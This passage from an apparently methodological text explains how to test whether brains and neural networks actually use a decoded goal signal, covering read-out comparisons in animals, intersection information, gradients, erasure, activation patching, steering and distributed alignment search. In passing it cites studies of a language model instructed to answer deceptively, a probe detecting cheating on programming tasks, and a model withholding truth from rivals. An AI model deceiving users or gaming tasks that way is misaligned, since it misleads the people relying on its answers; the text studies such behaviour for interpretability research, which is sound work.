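With real recordings, the comparison needs many held-out inputs on which the candidate read-outs give different answers. Such inputs are rare if the units share most of their error, as in the previous section. It also helps to include a read-out whose weights are fitted to the agent's behaviour, because it shows roughly how much of the behaviour any weighted sum of this activity could explain. A plain average has no weights to fit, so if it explains nearly as much, it is a serious candidate.

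Comparing a decoder's average accuracy with an animal's isn't enough to show that the animal uses the information the decoder reads. *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception by Combining Statistics, Intervention, and Behavior* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which two neurons both fire their first spike earlier for a green stimulus than for a blue one. The sum of the two spike times identifies the colour, but the brain reads only their difference, which is unrelated to colour, and gets the colour from the number of spikes. When the task becomes harder, the animal and a decoder of spike times both get worse, so their average performance looks similar. On individual trials, though, the animal is no more likely to be wrong when the decoder is wrong than when it is right.

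### A plain average in mice

In *Network influence determines the impact of cortical ensembles on stimulus detection*, Adesnik and Bounds (2025) compared read-outs of the mouse visual cortex. They trained mice to lick a water spout only when tilted lines appeared on a screen, and recorded which neurons responded to the lines. The mice did not have to judge the tilt. In an earlier conference abstract, Bounds and Adesnik (2025) explain that either a plain average of the activity or a weighted sum favouring the visually sensitive neurons could support detection, but the weighted sum would work better.

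To find out which read-out the mice used, the researchers made chosen neurons fire by shining light on them, a technique called optogenetics. If stimulation changes the activity of the whole area by Δr, the animal's evidence for lines changes by wᵀΔr. A read-out that favours sensitive neurons should respond more when the light activates those neurons than when it activates a random set. A plain average depends only on the total change in activity, including the effects on neurons that the light did not target. Suppose the light adds 30 spikes in the targeted neurons and their neighbours fire 20 fewer. The total then rises by 10 spikes, and a plain average changes by the same amount whichever neurons the light activated.

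The results fit the plain average. Activating ensembles of visually sensitive neurons affected behaviour no more than activating random ensembles, and the best predictor of an ensemble's effect was how much it changed activity in the surrounding network. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* adds that the mice did better when the lines themselves caused more activity in the visual cortex. Decoding models also matched the mice's performance better when they gave informative neurons no extra weight. The lack of difference between the two kinds of ensemble makes a strong preference for sensitive neurons unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

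Other recordings from the mouse visual cortex are evidence against a read-out that simply averages the neurons' responses. *Mouse V1 population correlates of visual detection rely on heterogeneity within neuronal response patterns* reports that the unevenness of the responses separated detected from missed stimuli better than their average did, and that even both measures together did not fully account for detection. This evidence is correlational, so unevenness might accompany detection without contributing to it. The stimulation experiment is better evidence about what the later stages read.

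A plain average can detect lines on a screen because they raise the total activity, but it may not work for goal location. When a goal moves to the right, some units may become more active while others become less active by the same amount. The entries of f′ then add up to zero, and no rescaling of a plain average can satisfy wᵀf′ = 1. An agent would then need unequal weights to tell where the goal is, although it could still use an average to tell whether there is one.

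### One set of weights for many stimuli

A brain or network that faces many different stimuli may use the same weights for all of them, even though other weights would be better for any particular pair. Ni, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *A general decoding strategy explains the relationship between behavior and correlated variability*, tested this idea in two monkeys. Two striped patches flashed on and off at the same tilt until the tilt of one changed, and the monkey earned a drink by looking at that patch. The change could be any of five sizes, which the monkey could not predict. Before each block of trials, a cue showed the monkey which patch was more likely to change.

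The researchers recorded from area V4 of the visual cortex on 46 days in one monkey and 28 in the other, averaging 39 and 19 units a day respectively. They fitted two linear decoders to the same responses. They trained the "specific" decoder to distinguish the starting tilt from the middle-sized change, and the "monkey's decoder" to predict whether the monkey would look at the patch, whether or not that was the correct response.

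When the monkey attended to the patch, the monkey's decoder got much better at identifying the change, while the specific decoder hardly improved. The monkey's decoder also did worse when the neurons' noise was more strongly correlated on average (r = −0.38 in one monkey and −0.30 in the other). The specific decoder's performance was not significantly related to the average noise correlation (r = −0.07 and 0.13). This makes sense if the specific decoder's weights cancel most of the shared noise and the monkey's weights do not.

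Ni and colleagues then built a circuit model of the visual cortex and gave it a general decoder, with one set of weights for every possible tilt. Attention improved this decoder about as much as it had improved the monkey's. To test this directly on the recordings, they trained decoders on one, two, three or four sizes of change. Decoders trained on more sizes followed the day-to-day performance of the monkey's decoder more closely (r = 0.25) and predicted more of the monkey's individual choices (r = 0.44).

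The effects are modest. The number of sizes explains about 19 per cent of the variation in how well the decoders predicted choices, and Ni and colleagues do not rule out other reasons why the monkeys' read-out was worse than the best one. The stimuli also varied only in tilt. But the result suggests a candidate read-out for a goal-seeking agent. An agent that has to reach goals anywhere on a grid probably doesn't have special weights for telling column 4 from column 5, so a probe trained on all goal locations is a better guess at its read-out than one trained on two neighbouring locations.

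Decoders fitted to choices can pick up signals that follow the decision. *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* shows such signals in the motion area MT. The researchers changed whether the early or the late part of a moving stimulus was more informative, and the monkeys changed which part they relied on. Choice signals in MT shifted in time too, but they always came later than the part of the stimulus that the monkeys were using, and another choice signal appeared after the stimulus had ended. Weights fitted to such signals would describe how the decision affects MT rather than how the brain reads MT.

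### Read-outs that change with training

In the depth experiment mentioned in the first section, Chowdhury and DeAngelis found that inactivating MT no longer impaired monkeys' coarse judgements of depth once the animals had trained on finer ones. The responses of MT neurons had not visibly changed, so a probe of MT would probably have worked as well as before. According to The Transmitter, the researchers proposed that the training had changed how the brain reads MT. In their commentary *Structure and Function Come Unglued in the Visual Cortex*, Wallisch and Movshon (2008) took the result as a challenge to the habit of assigning each visual area a fixed function.

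Training can also make perception depend more on a brain area. *Brains Are More Plastic Than We Thought* (Neuroscience News, 2017) describes a McGill University study in which inactivating MT had little effect on motion perception in subjects who had trained on moving stripes. After they trained on moving dots, inactivating MT impaired their perception of both dots and stripes. Training on dots also strengthened the relationship between a neuron's sensitivity to motion and how well the neuron predicted choices.

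Some changes are much faster. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018) reports that silencing small groups of MT neurons biased monkeys' choices, but the bias weakened during each session. The researchers suggest that later stages of processing adjusted their read-out within tens of minutes. They also found signs of compensation within a fraction of a second.

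An artificial network with fixed weights cannot relearn its read-out during an experiment, although its later layers may respond differently when the prompt changes. Fine-tuning, however, can change the read-out, and the same probe may still decode the goal just as accurately from a site the agent has stopped using. The read-out comparison therefore has to be repeated for each version of the agent.

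### Why brains may settle for a plain average

The best weights have to match the responses and noise of every neuron. Connections between neurons change in strength over hours and days, even without activity, so brains may not be able to maintain such weights. *Limits of optimal decoding under synaptic coarse-tuning* (Hendler, Segev and Shamir, 2026) calculates what happens to different read-outs when each weight contains a random error.

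In their model, N neurons help to distinguish a target from a distractor. Each neuron has noise variance a, and every pair has a noise correlation of c. The neurons differ in how much more they respond to the target than to the distractor. This difference has an average of μ and a standard deviation of s across neurons. A plain average gives every neuron the same weight. The optimal read-out subtracts neurons from one another in a way that cancels the shared noise and uses only the differences between neurons. The size of the random errors in the weights is κ. When the population is large and these errors are strong, the signal-to-noise ratios approach

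plain average: μ / √(2a(c + κ²))

optimal weights: s / √(2aκ²)

The optimal read-out removes c but not κ. It also discards the average response μ, which is usually the easiest part of the signal to use. The table shows results for 1,000 neurons, with example values a = 1, c = 0.1, μ = 1 and s = 0.5.

| Read-out | Exact weights | Strong random errors (κ² = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.2 | 1.6 |
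| Weights designed to be optimal | about 12 | 1.1 |

With exact weights, the optimal read-out is more than five times better than the average, and it keeps improving as the population grows. With strong random errors, in this example about ten times the size of the intended weights, it is worse than the average and adding neurons no longer helps. Hendler and colleagues argue that strong errors are the most realistic case for brains, and they found that extra layers or recurrent connections did not remove the limit.

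Drifting weights could explain why mice use a simple average when a better read-out seems available. This explanation doesn't apply to artificial networks, whose weights are fixed after training. A network may still read out the goal poorly, because training rewards only the final output.

### Intersection information

Comparing read-outs one at a time can miss the one that the system uses. Panzeri and colleagues propose a summary measure called intersection information, the part of the encoded information that also informs the choice. In its simplest form, it is the probability that a decoder identifies the stimulus correctly and the animal chooses correctly on the same trial. If the decoder's success and the animal's are unrelated when the stimulus is fixed, this probability is the product of their separate success rates.

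Suppose an agent has to go left or right to reach a goal, and a researcher compares its choices with a probe's read-outs on 100 grids.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 64 | 16 |
| Probe wrong | 6 | 14 |

The intersection information is 0.64. The probe is right on 80 of the 100 grids and the agent succeeds on 70, so the chance level is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and the highest possible value is 0.70. The agent succeeds on 64 of the 80 grids where the probe is right (80 per cent) but on only 6 of the 20 where the probe is wrong (30 per cent).

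Differences in difficulty can also produce this result. Suppose the probe succeeds on 95 per cent of easy grids and 65 per cent of hard ones, while the agent succeeds on 90 and 50 per cent. If half the grids are easy, the overall rates are 80 and 70 per cent, which gives a supposed chance level of 56 per cent for both being right. But even if the probe and agent fail independently within each half, both are right on 59 per cent of all grids. The chance level should therefore be calculated from grids of similar difficulty.

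Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant for behavior*, define a version that does not depend on any particular decoder. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. One bit is enough to tell whether the goal is on the left or the right. Their measure is the smaller of the information that the stimulus and the activity share about the choice and the information that the activity and the choice share about the stimulus. It cannot exceed the mutual information between any two of the three variables.

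For the example, we assume that left and right goals are equally common and produce the same error rates, and we treat the decoded side as the activity. The goal and the decoded side share 0.28 bits of information, the decoded side and the agent's choice share 0.24 bits, and the goal and the choice share 0.12 bits. In this symmetrical two-way case, the intersection information is the smallest of the three, 0.12 bits. The site could therefore account for all the information that the agent's choices carry about the goal.

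If the probe and the agent had failed independently, the measure would have dropped to 0.04 bits, not zero, because both would still depend on the true goal. A researcher can estimate this baseline by shuffling the decoded goals among grids with the same true goal.

Pica and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated brain in which sensory information could reach the decision through a model of the parietal cortex or through a bypass. The intersection information in the parietal cortex rose as the decision relied more on that region and less on the bypass. They suggest using the measure to exclude candidates, since activity with no intersection information cannot contribute to performance.

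High intersection information is less conclusive because, as with choice correlations, a neuron that the brain ignores can have a high value just because its activity is correlated with that of a neuron the brain uses. Panzeri and colleagues explain that recording both neurons can help. If the two together have more intersection information than either alone, the brain probably uses both to guide behaviour. Otherwise, only an intervention can show which one it uses.

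### How much of the goal's effect passes through a site

In an artificial network, researchers can calculate the read-out weights for small changes in activity because they know every weight in the later layers. They first need a single number, y, that describes the agent's tendency to act. A language model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. For such a model, y can be the logit for "right" minus the logit for "left".

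The gradient J lists how much y changes per unit of change in each unit's activity at the site, while the activity at all other positions in the same layer stays as it was. Software for training networks computes all of these numbers in one backward pass. For a small change Δ in activity,

y(r + Δ) ≈ y(r) + J·Δ

where J·Δ = J₁Δ₁ + J₂Δ₂ + … + J_NΔ_N. The gradient does the job of the read-out weights w, but it is measured in logits instead of columns.

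When the goal moves one cell to the right, activity at the site changes by f′, so the site should change the action score by J·f′. To find the total change, the researcher runs the network on the same grid with the goal moved one cell. Suppose that y rises by 2.0 logits in total and J·f′ is 0.3. The share of the effect that passes through the site is then

0.3 / 2.0 = 15 per cent

The other 85 per cent reaches the output by other routes, such as other positions in the text.

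As a check on the calculation, the contributions of all positions in a layer should add up to 2.0 logits, because in a standard transformer everything the later layers receive about the goal passes through that layer's activity. If they add up to only 1.5, the linear approximation has missed a quarter of the effect, and the 15 per cent is correspondingly uncertain. Shares from different layers should not be added, because the same signal may pass through several layers.

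Shares can also be negative. If one position contributes 3.0 logits and another −1.0, their shares are 150 and −50 per cent. A site with several positions can have a share near zero because their contributions cancel, so it helps to look at each position separately.

Averaging too early can also hide an effect. Suppose on half of the grids the gradient J is +1 and the unit's activity rises by 1 when the goal moves, and on the other half J is −1 and the activity falls by 1. The unit adds 1 logit every time, but the average gradient and the average change in activity are both zero. It is safer to multiply J by the change in activity for each pair of grids and then average the products.

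### The null space of the gradient

The null space of J is the set of all changes in activity, Δ, for which J·Δ = 0. Small changes of this kind leave the action score unchanged. For a site with 1,000 units and one action score, the null space has 999 dimensions. If the agent can move in four directions, only the three independent differences between the four logits affect its choice, so the null space has at least 997 dimensions.

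The spike-time example from Panzeri and colleagues shows how a signal can disappear in the null space. If the stimulus raises the activity of two units equally, then f′ = (1, 1). If the output depends on the difference between them, then J = (1, −1) and J·f′ = 1 − 1 = 0. The site carries information about the stimulus and influences the choice, but none of that information reaches the output. A least-squares probe may also lie in the null space, for the reasons given in the section on choosing a probe.

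The network can use the signal even when the angle between f′ and J is large. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular, and the cosine of the angle between two random ones is typically about 0.03. If f′ has a length of 1, J has a length of 10 and the cosine is 0.03, then J·f′ is 0.3 logits, the same 15 per cent as in the example, although the angle is 88 degrees. A researcher should therefore compare J·f′ with the effects of random directions of the same length as f′, and with the total change in the score.

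The null space also changes with the input, because J does. A direction that has no effect on one grid may matter on another, so a researcher has to test it with the gradients from many grids before calling it inert.

### Why a gradient is only local

A gradient describes the effect of small changes to the network's actual activity, and it may not predict the effect of larger ones. Many networks contain units that stay at zero until their input passes a threshold. If such a unit has a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.2, its gradient is zero. But moving the goal five columns might raise the input to 3, which would switch the unit on and could change the agent's action.

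Redundancy can hide a site's role in the same way. A later unit might respond fully if either of two copies of the goal signal is active. When both are active, a small change in one makes no difference, so the gradient is zero at both sites. But removing both copies would stop the unit from responding. A share near zero is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use a site, especially when probes find the same goal elsewhere.

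Taking smaller steps reduces the error. The researcher can move the activity gradually from its value for one goal to its value for another, recompute J at each step and add up the changes in y. With enough steps, the sum equals the effect of replacing the activity outright, as activation patching does.

Even a rough estimate of a site's share of the goal signal helps predict what patching that site will do. If the agent prefers "right" by 1.5 logits and the patched site would contribute only 0.3 logits towards "left", patching it alone should leave the action unchanged, even though the site carries part of the goal signal. The effect would be visible in the logits but not in a count of changed actions.

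## Changing the decoded goal and watching the behaviour

A gradient estimates what would happen if the activity at a site changed slightly. In an intervention, a researcher makes the change, runs the rest of the network on the altered activity and records what the agent does. If removing the goal from a site makes the agent go astray, the agent needs something at that site. If writing a new goal into the site makes the agent head for that goal, the agent uses the goal that the site represents.

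### What counts as following a new goal

A changed action is weak evidence that the network uses the decoded goal. When a goal lies diagonally from the agent on an open grid, two of the four moves bring the agent closer, so an agent moving at random will step towards the goal half the time. The researcher should therefore look at where the agent ends up.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe a recovery score that adapts easily to goals on a grid:

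recovery = (new destination − old destination) / (new goal − old destination)

Positions are measured in columns. A recovery of 1 means the agent goes all the way to the new goal, and 0 means it ignores the change. In the linear model from the first section, overwriting the goal at site A alone should give a recovery of a_A, the site's share of the behavioural estimate. The score becomes unstable when the two goals are close together. A mean of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because it may come from runs that all stop halfway or from an even mix of runs that reach the new goal and runs that ignore it.

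The researcher should write down the site, the size of the change and the predicted destination on each test grid before running anything. Every intervention also needs some controls:

- Swap activity between inputs that have the same goal but different walls and starting positions. The destination should not change.
- Change the activity by the same amount in random directions. A random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions holds on average only a thousandth of the activity's squared length, so erasing one is a very mild disturbance. The control should match the size of the change as well as the number of directions.
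- Test the altered agent on tasks that don't involve the goal, such as writing legal moves or saying where the walls are. If it fails these too, the intervention has damaged more than the goal.

### Erasing the goal

Amnesic probing, the method of Elazar and colleagues' 2021 study, tests a probe by erasing what it has found. The researcher trains a probe with weights p, removes the part of the activity that lies along p, and measures how behaviour changes:

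r̃ = r − (pᵀr / pᵀp) p

One round of erasure rarely removes all information about the goal. In the two-unit example with f′ = (1, 0) and probe weights (1, −0.8), activity still changes by about (0.39, 0.49) per column after the erasure. An agent that reads only unit 1 would keep 39 per cent of its response to the goal, and a new probe could decode the goal again.

Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the step, training a new probe each time on what was left. *LEACE* (2023) repeated their work on parts of speech and found two faults in this procedure. After 20 rounds, it had removed hundreds of dimensions, but a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. Any change in behaviour might therefore come from the other information in those dimensions. The study's own method, also called LEACE, calculates a single projection that provably removes all linear information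 about the variable. The two methods also give different results for where the network needs the information. The older one had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, while probes for parts of speech do best in earlier layers.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends LEACE or a simpler alternative called mean projection. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average activity of the other classes to the average activity of that class. For a goal probe, the classes could be the grid's columns.

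Erasing the goal should reduce the slope from regressing the agent's destination on the true goal from 1 to 1 − a_A. If the agent reads only this site, the slope should be zero, and the agent should head for the same column on average wherever the goal is. Before interpreting the result, the researcher should train new probes on the erased activity, including a small nonlinear one, because linear erasure can leave a nonlinear encoding of the goal intact.

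Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tried erasure on a 27-million-parameter network that solves mazes by repeatedly updating two internal states, a fast low-level one and a slow high-level one. Linear probes decoded whether the network's route validly connected the start to the goal, with 95.7 per cent accuracy from the high-level state and 92.1 per cent from the low-level one. Removing the probes' directions affected the solutions about as little as removing random directions. But the probes decoded properties of the maze and the route, such as whether the route was valid, and not the goal's coordinates, and a network can produce a valid route without using a representation of whether that route is valid.

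### Taking a probe's direction apart

A probe's direction may combine features that drive behaviour with features that don't. *Decodability is Not Causality* used a sparse autoencoder to separate the two kinds in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activity as a sum of features, each with its own direction and most inactive at any time. Gemma had instructions to answer deceptively when judging statements true or false, but a probe could still distinguish the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly.

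The 16,384 features were ranked twice, first by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and then by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each. Only about 12 per cent of the top features were at the top of both rankings. Features were then removed 16 at a time.

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
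| Those that contribute most to the probe's output, counting how active they are | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features closest to the probe's direction changed the probe's output three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. It flipped fewer even though it was the larger disturbance, taking away 13.9 per cent of the length of the activity vector, compared with 5.7 per cent. The model always answered "True" or "False", so the flips did not come from a general breakdown.

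The probe's direction may still have been useful. Removing the whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, and the most effective set of 16 features came from combining the probe's output with each feature's activity. *Decodability is Not Causality* also reports a smaller gap when the researchers ranked the features on half the data and removed them on the other half. Removing the features high in both rankings then flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, and removing those that only the probe ranked highly flipped 8.5 per cent.

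The direction of the flips matters too. In one test with 800 statements, removing the features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, so it pushed the model towards "False" whatever the facts were. Similarly, if changing a goal-seeking agent's activity made it drift left on every grid, that would show that the activity affects movement, but not that the agent uses that activity to determine its goal.

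A second case shows why it helps to check first how much of a probe's signal an autoencoder's reconstruction keeps. For a probe that detects cheating on programming tasks, the reconstruction kept only 26 per cent. Removing features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the network's real activity. The features could not be used to test the probe because most of its signal was in the part of the activity that the autoencoder had failed to capture.

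### Swapping in activity from another goal

Swapping, or activation patching, replaces a goal instead of removing it. The researcher runs the agent on a donor grid, records the activity at one site in the network, and pastes it into the same site while the agent works on a recipient grid with a different goal.

The donor's activity may also carry its next action or the direction to its goal, so the grids have to differ in more than the goal. Suppose the recipient grid has the agent in column 4 and the goal in column 12, while the donor grid has the agent in column 10 and the goal in column 7. After the swap, the agent writes out its whole route.

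| What the swapped activity supplies | Where the agent should go |
|---|---|
| The goal's location | Right, to column 7 |
| The displacement to the goal | Left, to column 1 |
| The next action | One step left, then right to column 12 |
| Nothing that the agent uses | Right, to column 12 |

If the agent rereads the grid before choosing each step, the researcher has to repeat the swap every time. The agent should then step right from column 4 and left from column 10, and stop at column 7.

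Swapping every position in a layer is a useful check on the code. If the two prompts have the same length and layout, later layers receive what they received in the donor run, so the output must be the donor's. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove this for standard transformers in *Whose Effect Is It?*. The swap doesn't test any particular site, but if the output differs from the donor's, the experiment has a bug. Swapping only some positions doesn't guarantee the donor's output. In one language model, swapping the activity at only two words changed the answer about 120 per cent as much as changing the whole input did.

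In the maze network, the swaps had much larger effects than the erasures. Replacing the low-level state with one from another maze reduced the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth of the network's 16 steps onwards. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step, when it reduced the share by 26 points. The probe results did not reveal this difference, because probes had decoded the route's validity from both states.

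However, valid routes could drop either because the network drew the donor maze's route or because the swap disrupted its processing. The donor's route would usually run into walls in the recipient maze, so both cases would produce invalid routes. Scoring the output against the donor's goal would distinguish the two. Rodrigues and Kang have better evidence of this kind for Sudoku, where swapping a high-level state moved the answer towards the donor puzzle and even overwrote some of the recipient's given digits.

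A swap can move behaviour in the expected direction but not as far as expected, as happened in the vision network that counts objects. As the first section described, pasting one object's middle-layer activity from a two-object image into a one-object image could change the answer from 1 to 2. When Huang and Chang took that activity from a three-object image instead, the answer still rose only to 2. When they used a four-object image, no combination of objects that they tried brought the answer to 4. Probes had also found only a weak trace of the count in the objects' patches, so these patches seem to contribute to the count without holding the total.

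The summary token, from which the network takes its answer, showed the opposite pattern. Probes could decode the count from it with about 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the token there did not change the answer. The answer followed the swapped token only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information into the token in the middle layers, which would overwrite the swapped content. They found the same patterns across 20 pairs of images, all in one network.

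### Steering to a chosen goal

Steering changes the decoded goal without using a donor. To steer the agent towards column 7, the researcher averages the activity over many inputs with the goal in that column, subtracts the average for the current goal and adds the difference to the activity. If walls and starting positions are balanced across the goals, averaging removes most of the unrelated differences that a single donor would introduce. Adding the difference for a move of δ columns should shift the destination by a_A·δ, so doubling δ should double the shift and reversing its sign should reverse the shift. The weights of an unregularised probe are a poor choice of steering direction because changing the activity along them may not affect behaviour.

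*Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that decoding and steering together are a stronger test than either alone, because a direction can carry information about a variable without controlling the model's choices. Decoding and steering also often succeed at different layers. In Chameleon-7B, a model described in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the full activity worked equally well at every layer, but intervention worked only in one early region. The probe had picked up a difference in vocabulary between the two tasks. In another model, BAGEL, the variable could be decoded only in certain layers, and intervening along a single direction had no effect.

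The size of the push matters, and so does whether the behaviour has room to change. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe perfectly decoded the truth from a language model that could answer an ally or a rival. The researchers pushed the activity along the probe's direction at four strengths, the largest of which was 8.6 per cent of the activity's typical length. The pushes did not systematically change how often the model told rivals the truth. But in one set of runs the model never told rivals the truth even without a push, so a push could only have raised the rate, and the researchers limit their conclusion accordingly. Similarly, if an agent's goal is already in the leftmost column, steering cannot send the agent further left.

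Very strong pushes are no better, because they produce activity that the network never produces by itself. For a grid with 11 columns, a sensible upper limit on the size of the push is the largest difference between the network's average activity for one real goal and its average activity for another.

### Searching for a direction that redirects the agent

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of the activity to swap. It starts with a random direction d of length 1 and swaps only the activity along it:

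r̃ = r + (d·Δ) d

where Δ is the donor's activity minus the recipient's. The method then adjusts d over many pairs of inputs until the output matches what the donor's value should produce. Because d is trained on the outcome, its success on the training pairs proves little, and the researcher has to test it on pairs with new grids.

The main weakness remains even with new pairs. DAS usually optimises a direction to make the donor's answer as likely as possible, and a learned direction can change the output more than swapping the entire site. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the two at 18,221 sites in six small language models and found that the learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489.

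The gradient J from the previous section explains how a part can outdo the whole. For small changes, swapping the whole site changes the action score by J·Δ, while swapping along d changes it by (J·d)(d·Δ). The largest value that any direction can reach for one pair of inputs is

½ (J·Δ + |J||Δ|)

where |J| and |Δ| are the lengths of the two vectors. The best d lies halfway between the direction in which the activity changes and the direction to which the output is most sensitive. In the previous section's example, Δ had a length of 1, J a length of 10, and the cosine between them was 0.03. Swapping the whole site would change the score by 0.3 logits, but the best single direction would change it by 5.15, more than twice the effect of actually moving the goal. One direction has to serve many pairs in practice, which reduces the excess.

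Changing DAS's training target removes most of the overshoot. In the last layer's output, directions trained in the usual way had typical effects of 1.64 to 3.00 times the effect of changing the whole input, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the directions to match that effect instead of exceeding it, the directions' effects were typically within 3 per cent of it. At earlier sites, which carry only part of the effect, the target has to be the effect of swapping the whole site. If that swap gives a recovery of 0.15, DAS should be trained to find a direction that also gives 0.15, even if another direction could send the agent all the way to the new goal.

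Much of the excess inside the networks came from attention. In one small model judging a film review, swapping the activity at a verb produced 9% of the full change in the answer, while the learned direction produced 86%. When the researchers held all later attention at its original values, the learned direction's effect also dropped to 9%. The direction had worked mainly by making later positions attend more to the verb, which the real change of input hardly did.

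### Effects through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described how a swap can create an effect that the network does not normally produce. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. Suppose its input x is the goal's column. The network sets the units to (x, 0, x) and outputs twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Unit 1 varies with the goal but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 is connected to the output but dormant, because it is always zero. Only unit 3 carries the goal to the output.

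We now swap from a run with the goal in column 7 into a run with the goal in column 3, along the direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally. Unit 1 differs by 4 between the two runs, and the swap spreads this difference over both units, raising each by 2. The hidden activity changes from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. The agent would go to the new goal, although unit 3 is still 3.

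Swapping all three units also gives 7, so comparing the sizes of the two effects would not reveal the problem. The researcher can reveal it by removing the disconnected part of the direction and swapping along unit 2 alone. This swap changes nothing, because unit 2 is zero in both runs. The researcher can also check whether any part of the altered activity is outside its normal range, as unit 2 is here.

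The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, by supplying the recipient's name. The researchers used DAS to find a direction in one layer that seemed to carry the order of the names. Swapping the activity along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, but swapping the entire layer's activity increased it by 8 per cent. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, swapping along the rest reduced the preference by only 13.5 per cent.

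Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-unit network gives the objection some support, since rotating the coordinates of its hidden layer turns the "illusory" direction into the faithful one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

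Someone testing a goal probe needs to know whether a real change of goal would change the network's activity in the same way as the swap, but doesn't need to settle what counts as an illusion. In the GPT-2 case, a real change would not do this, because the real change in the whole layer did not weaken the right answer.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) generalises the problem to any intervention that takes activity outside the range the network produces. Some of these departures are harmless because they lie in directions that do not affect behaviour, but others activate hidden pathways. Even an ordinary swap can take activity outside that range, since the pasted activity is normal by itself but may never occur alongside the recipient's activity elsewhere.

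### Why an intervention may fail

When an intervention has no effect, another copy of the goal may still reach the output. Barez and colleagues warn about this for amnesic probing in particular. Experimenters can address the problem by simultaneously changing every site where probes find the goal, then restoring the sites one at a time. If two sites supply the estimate in parallel, changing both should give a recovery of a_A + a_B.

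A network may also compensate for an intervention. Makelov and colleagues mention backup components in language models, which are normally inactive but take over when another component changes. Brains may also compensate, since the effect of silencing parts of the motion area MT weakened during each session. A backup component takes over within a single run, so testing faster does not prevent this. The researcher has to compare the activity of later components with and without the intervention and hold the ones that change at their original values.

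Noise can hide a site's contribution even when other sites don't compensate for its loss, as may have happened when researchers silenced VIP. Average performance is therefore a poor measure of whether a site contributes. Shifting the goal signal at the site and measuring how far the destination shifts is a more sensitive test, because a site that contributes to the choice of destination will move it however noisy the site is.

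Silencing a brain area can also disrupt behaviour for reasons that have little to do with the information the area carries. Other areas may stop working normally without its steady background input, so an animal may fail a task even if the silenced area held no information relevant to it. Setting a layer's activity to zero in an artificial network carries the same risk, because later layers learned to work with activity that is rarely zero. Replacing the layer's activity with its activity on another input with the same goal keeps the background roughly normal. If that swap is harmless but a swap from an input with a different goal redirects the agent, general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

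The table lists the main results a researcher may get, what else could explain them, and which test to run next.

| Result | Rival readings | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the goal changes nothing | The goal is unused here, other copies replace it, or the erasure was incomplete | Train new probes on the erased activity, then erase the goal at all sites together |
| Erasing the goal makes the agent wander | The agent needs the goal from this site, or the erasure caused general damage | Erase equally large random parts of the activity, then swap in another goal |
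| A swap changes nothing | The site is wrong, later layers overwrite it, or its share is too small to change the action | Look at the logits, swap the whole layer, then narrow down to smaller groups of positions |
| A swap changes the action, but the agent doesn't reach the new goal | The activity carries the next action or the displacement, the site has only a partial share, or the swap caused damage | Vary the donor's starting position and run same-goal swaps |
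| Steering works only with very strong pushes | The site's share is small, or the activity has left its normal range | Limit the push to differences between real goals and compare it with random pushes of equal size |
| A learned direction does more than swapping the whole site | The training objective rewards excess, or the direction wakes a dormant pathway | Retrain it to match the whole-site effect, remove its disconnected part and hold attention fixed |
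| The agent reaches the new goal and the controls are clean | The agent uses the goal at this site, or the swap carries a route that happens to end there | Repeat with new walls and starting positions that require a different route |

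## Goal signals in brains that have been traced to steering

Researchers have come closer to tracing a goal signal all the way to behaviour in the fruit fly than in any other animal. A fly will often walk straight for hundreds of body lengths at an arbitrary angle to a distant landmark such as the sun, and it turns back if something turns it off course. To do this, it needs both the direction it is facing (its heading) and the direction it is trying to keep (its goal). Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (*Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, 2024) and Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (*Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, 2024) worked out how the fly's brain combines the two into a command to turn left or right. Both groups had tethered flies walk on a floating ball in front of a screen with one bright bar, which moved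 as the fly turned, as a distant landmark would.

### Telling the goal from the heading

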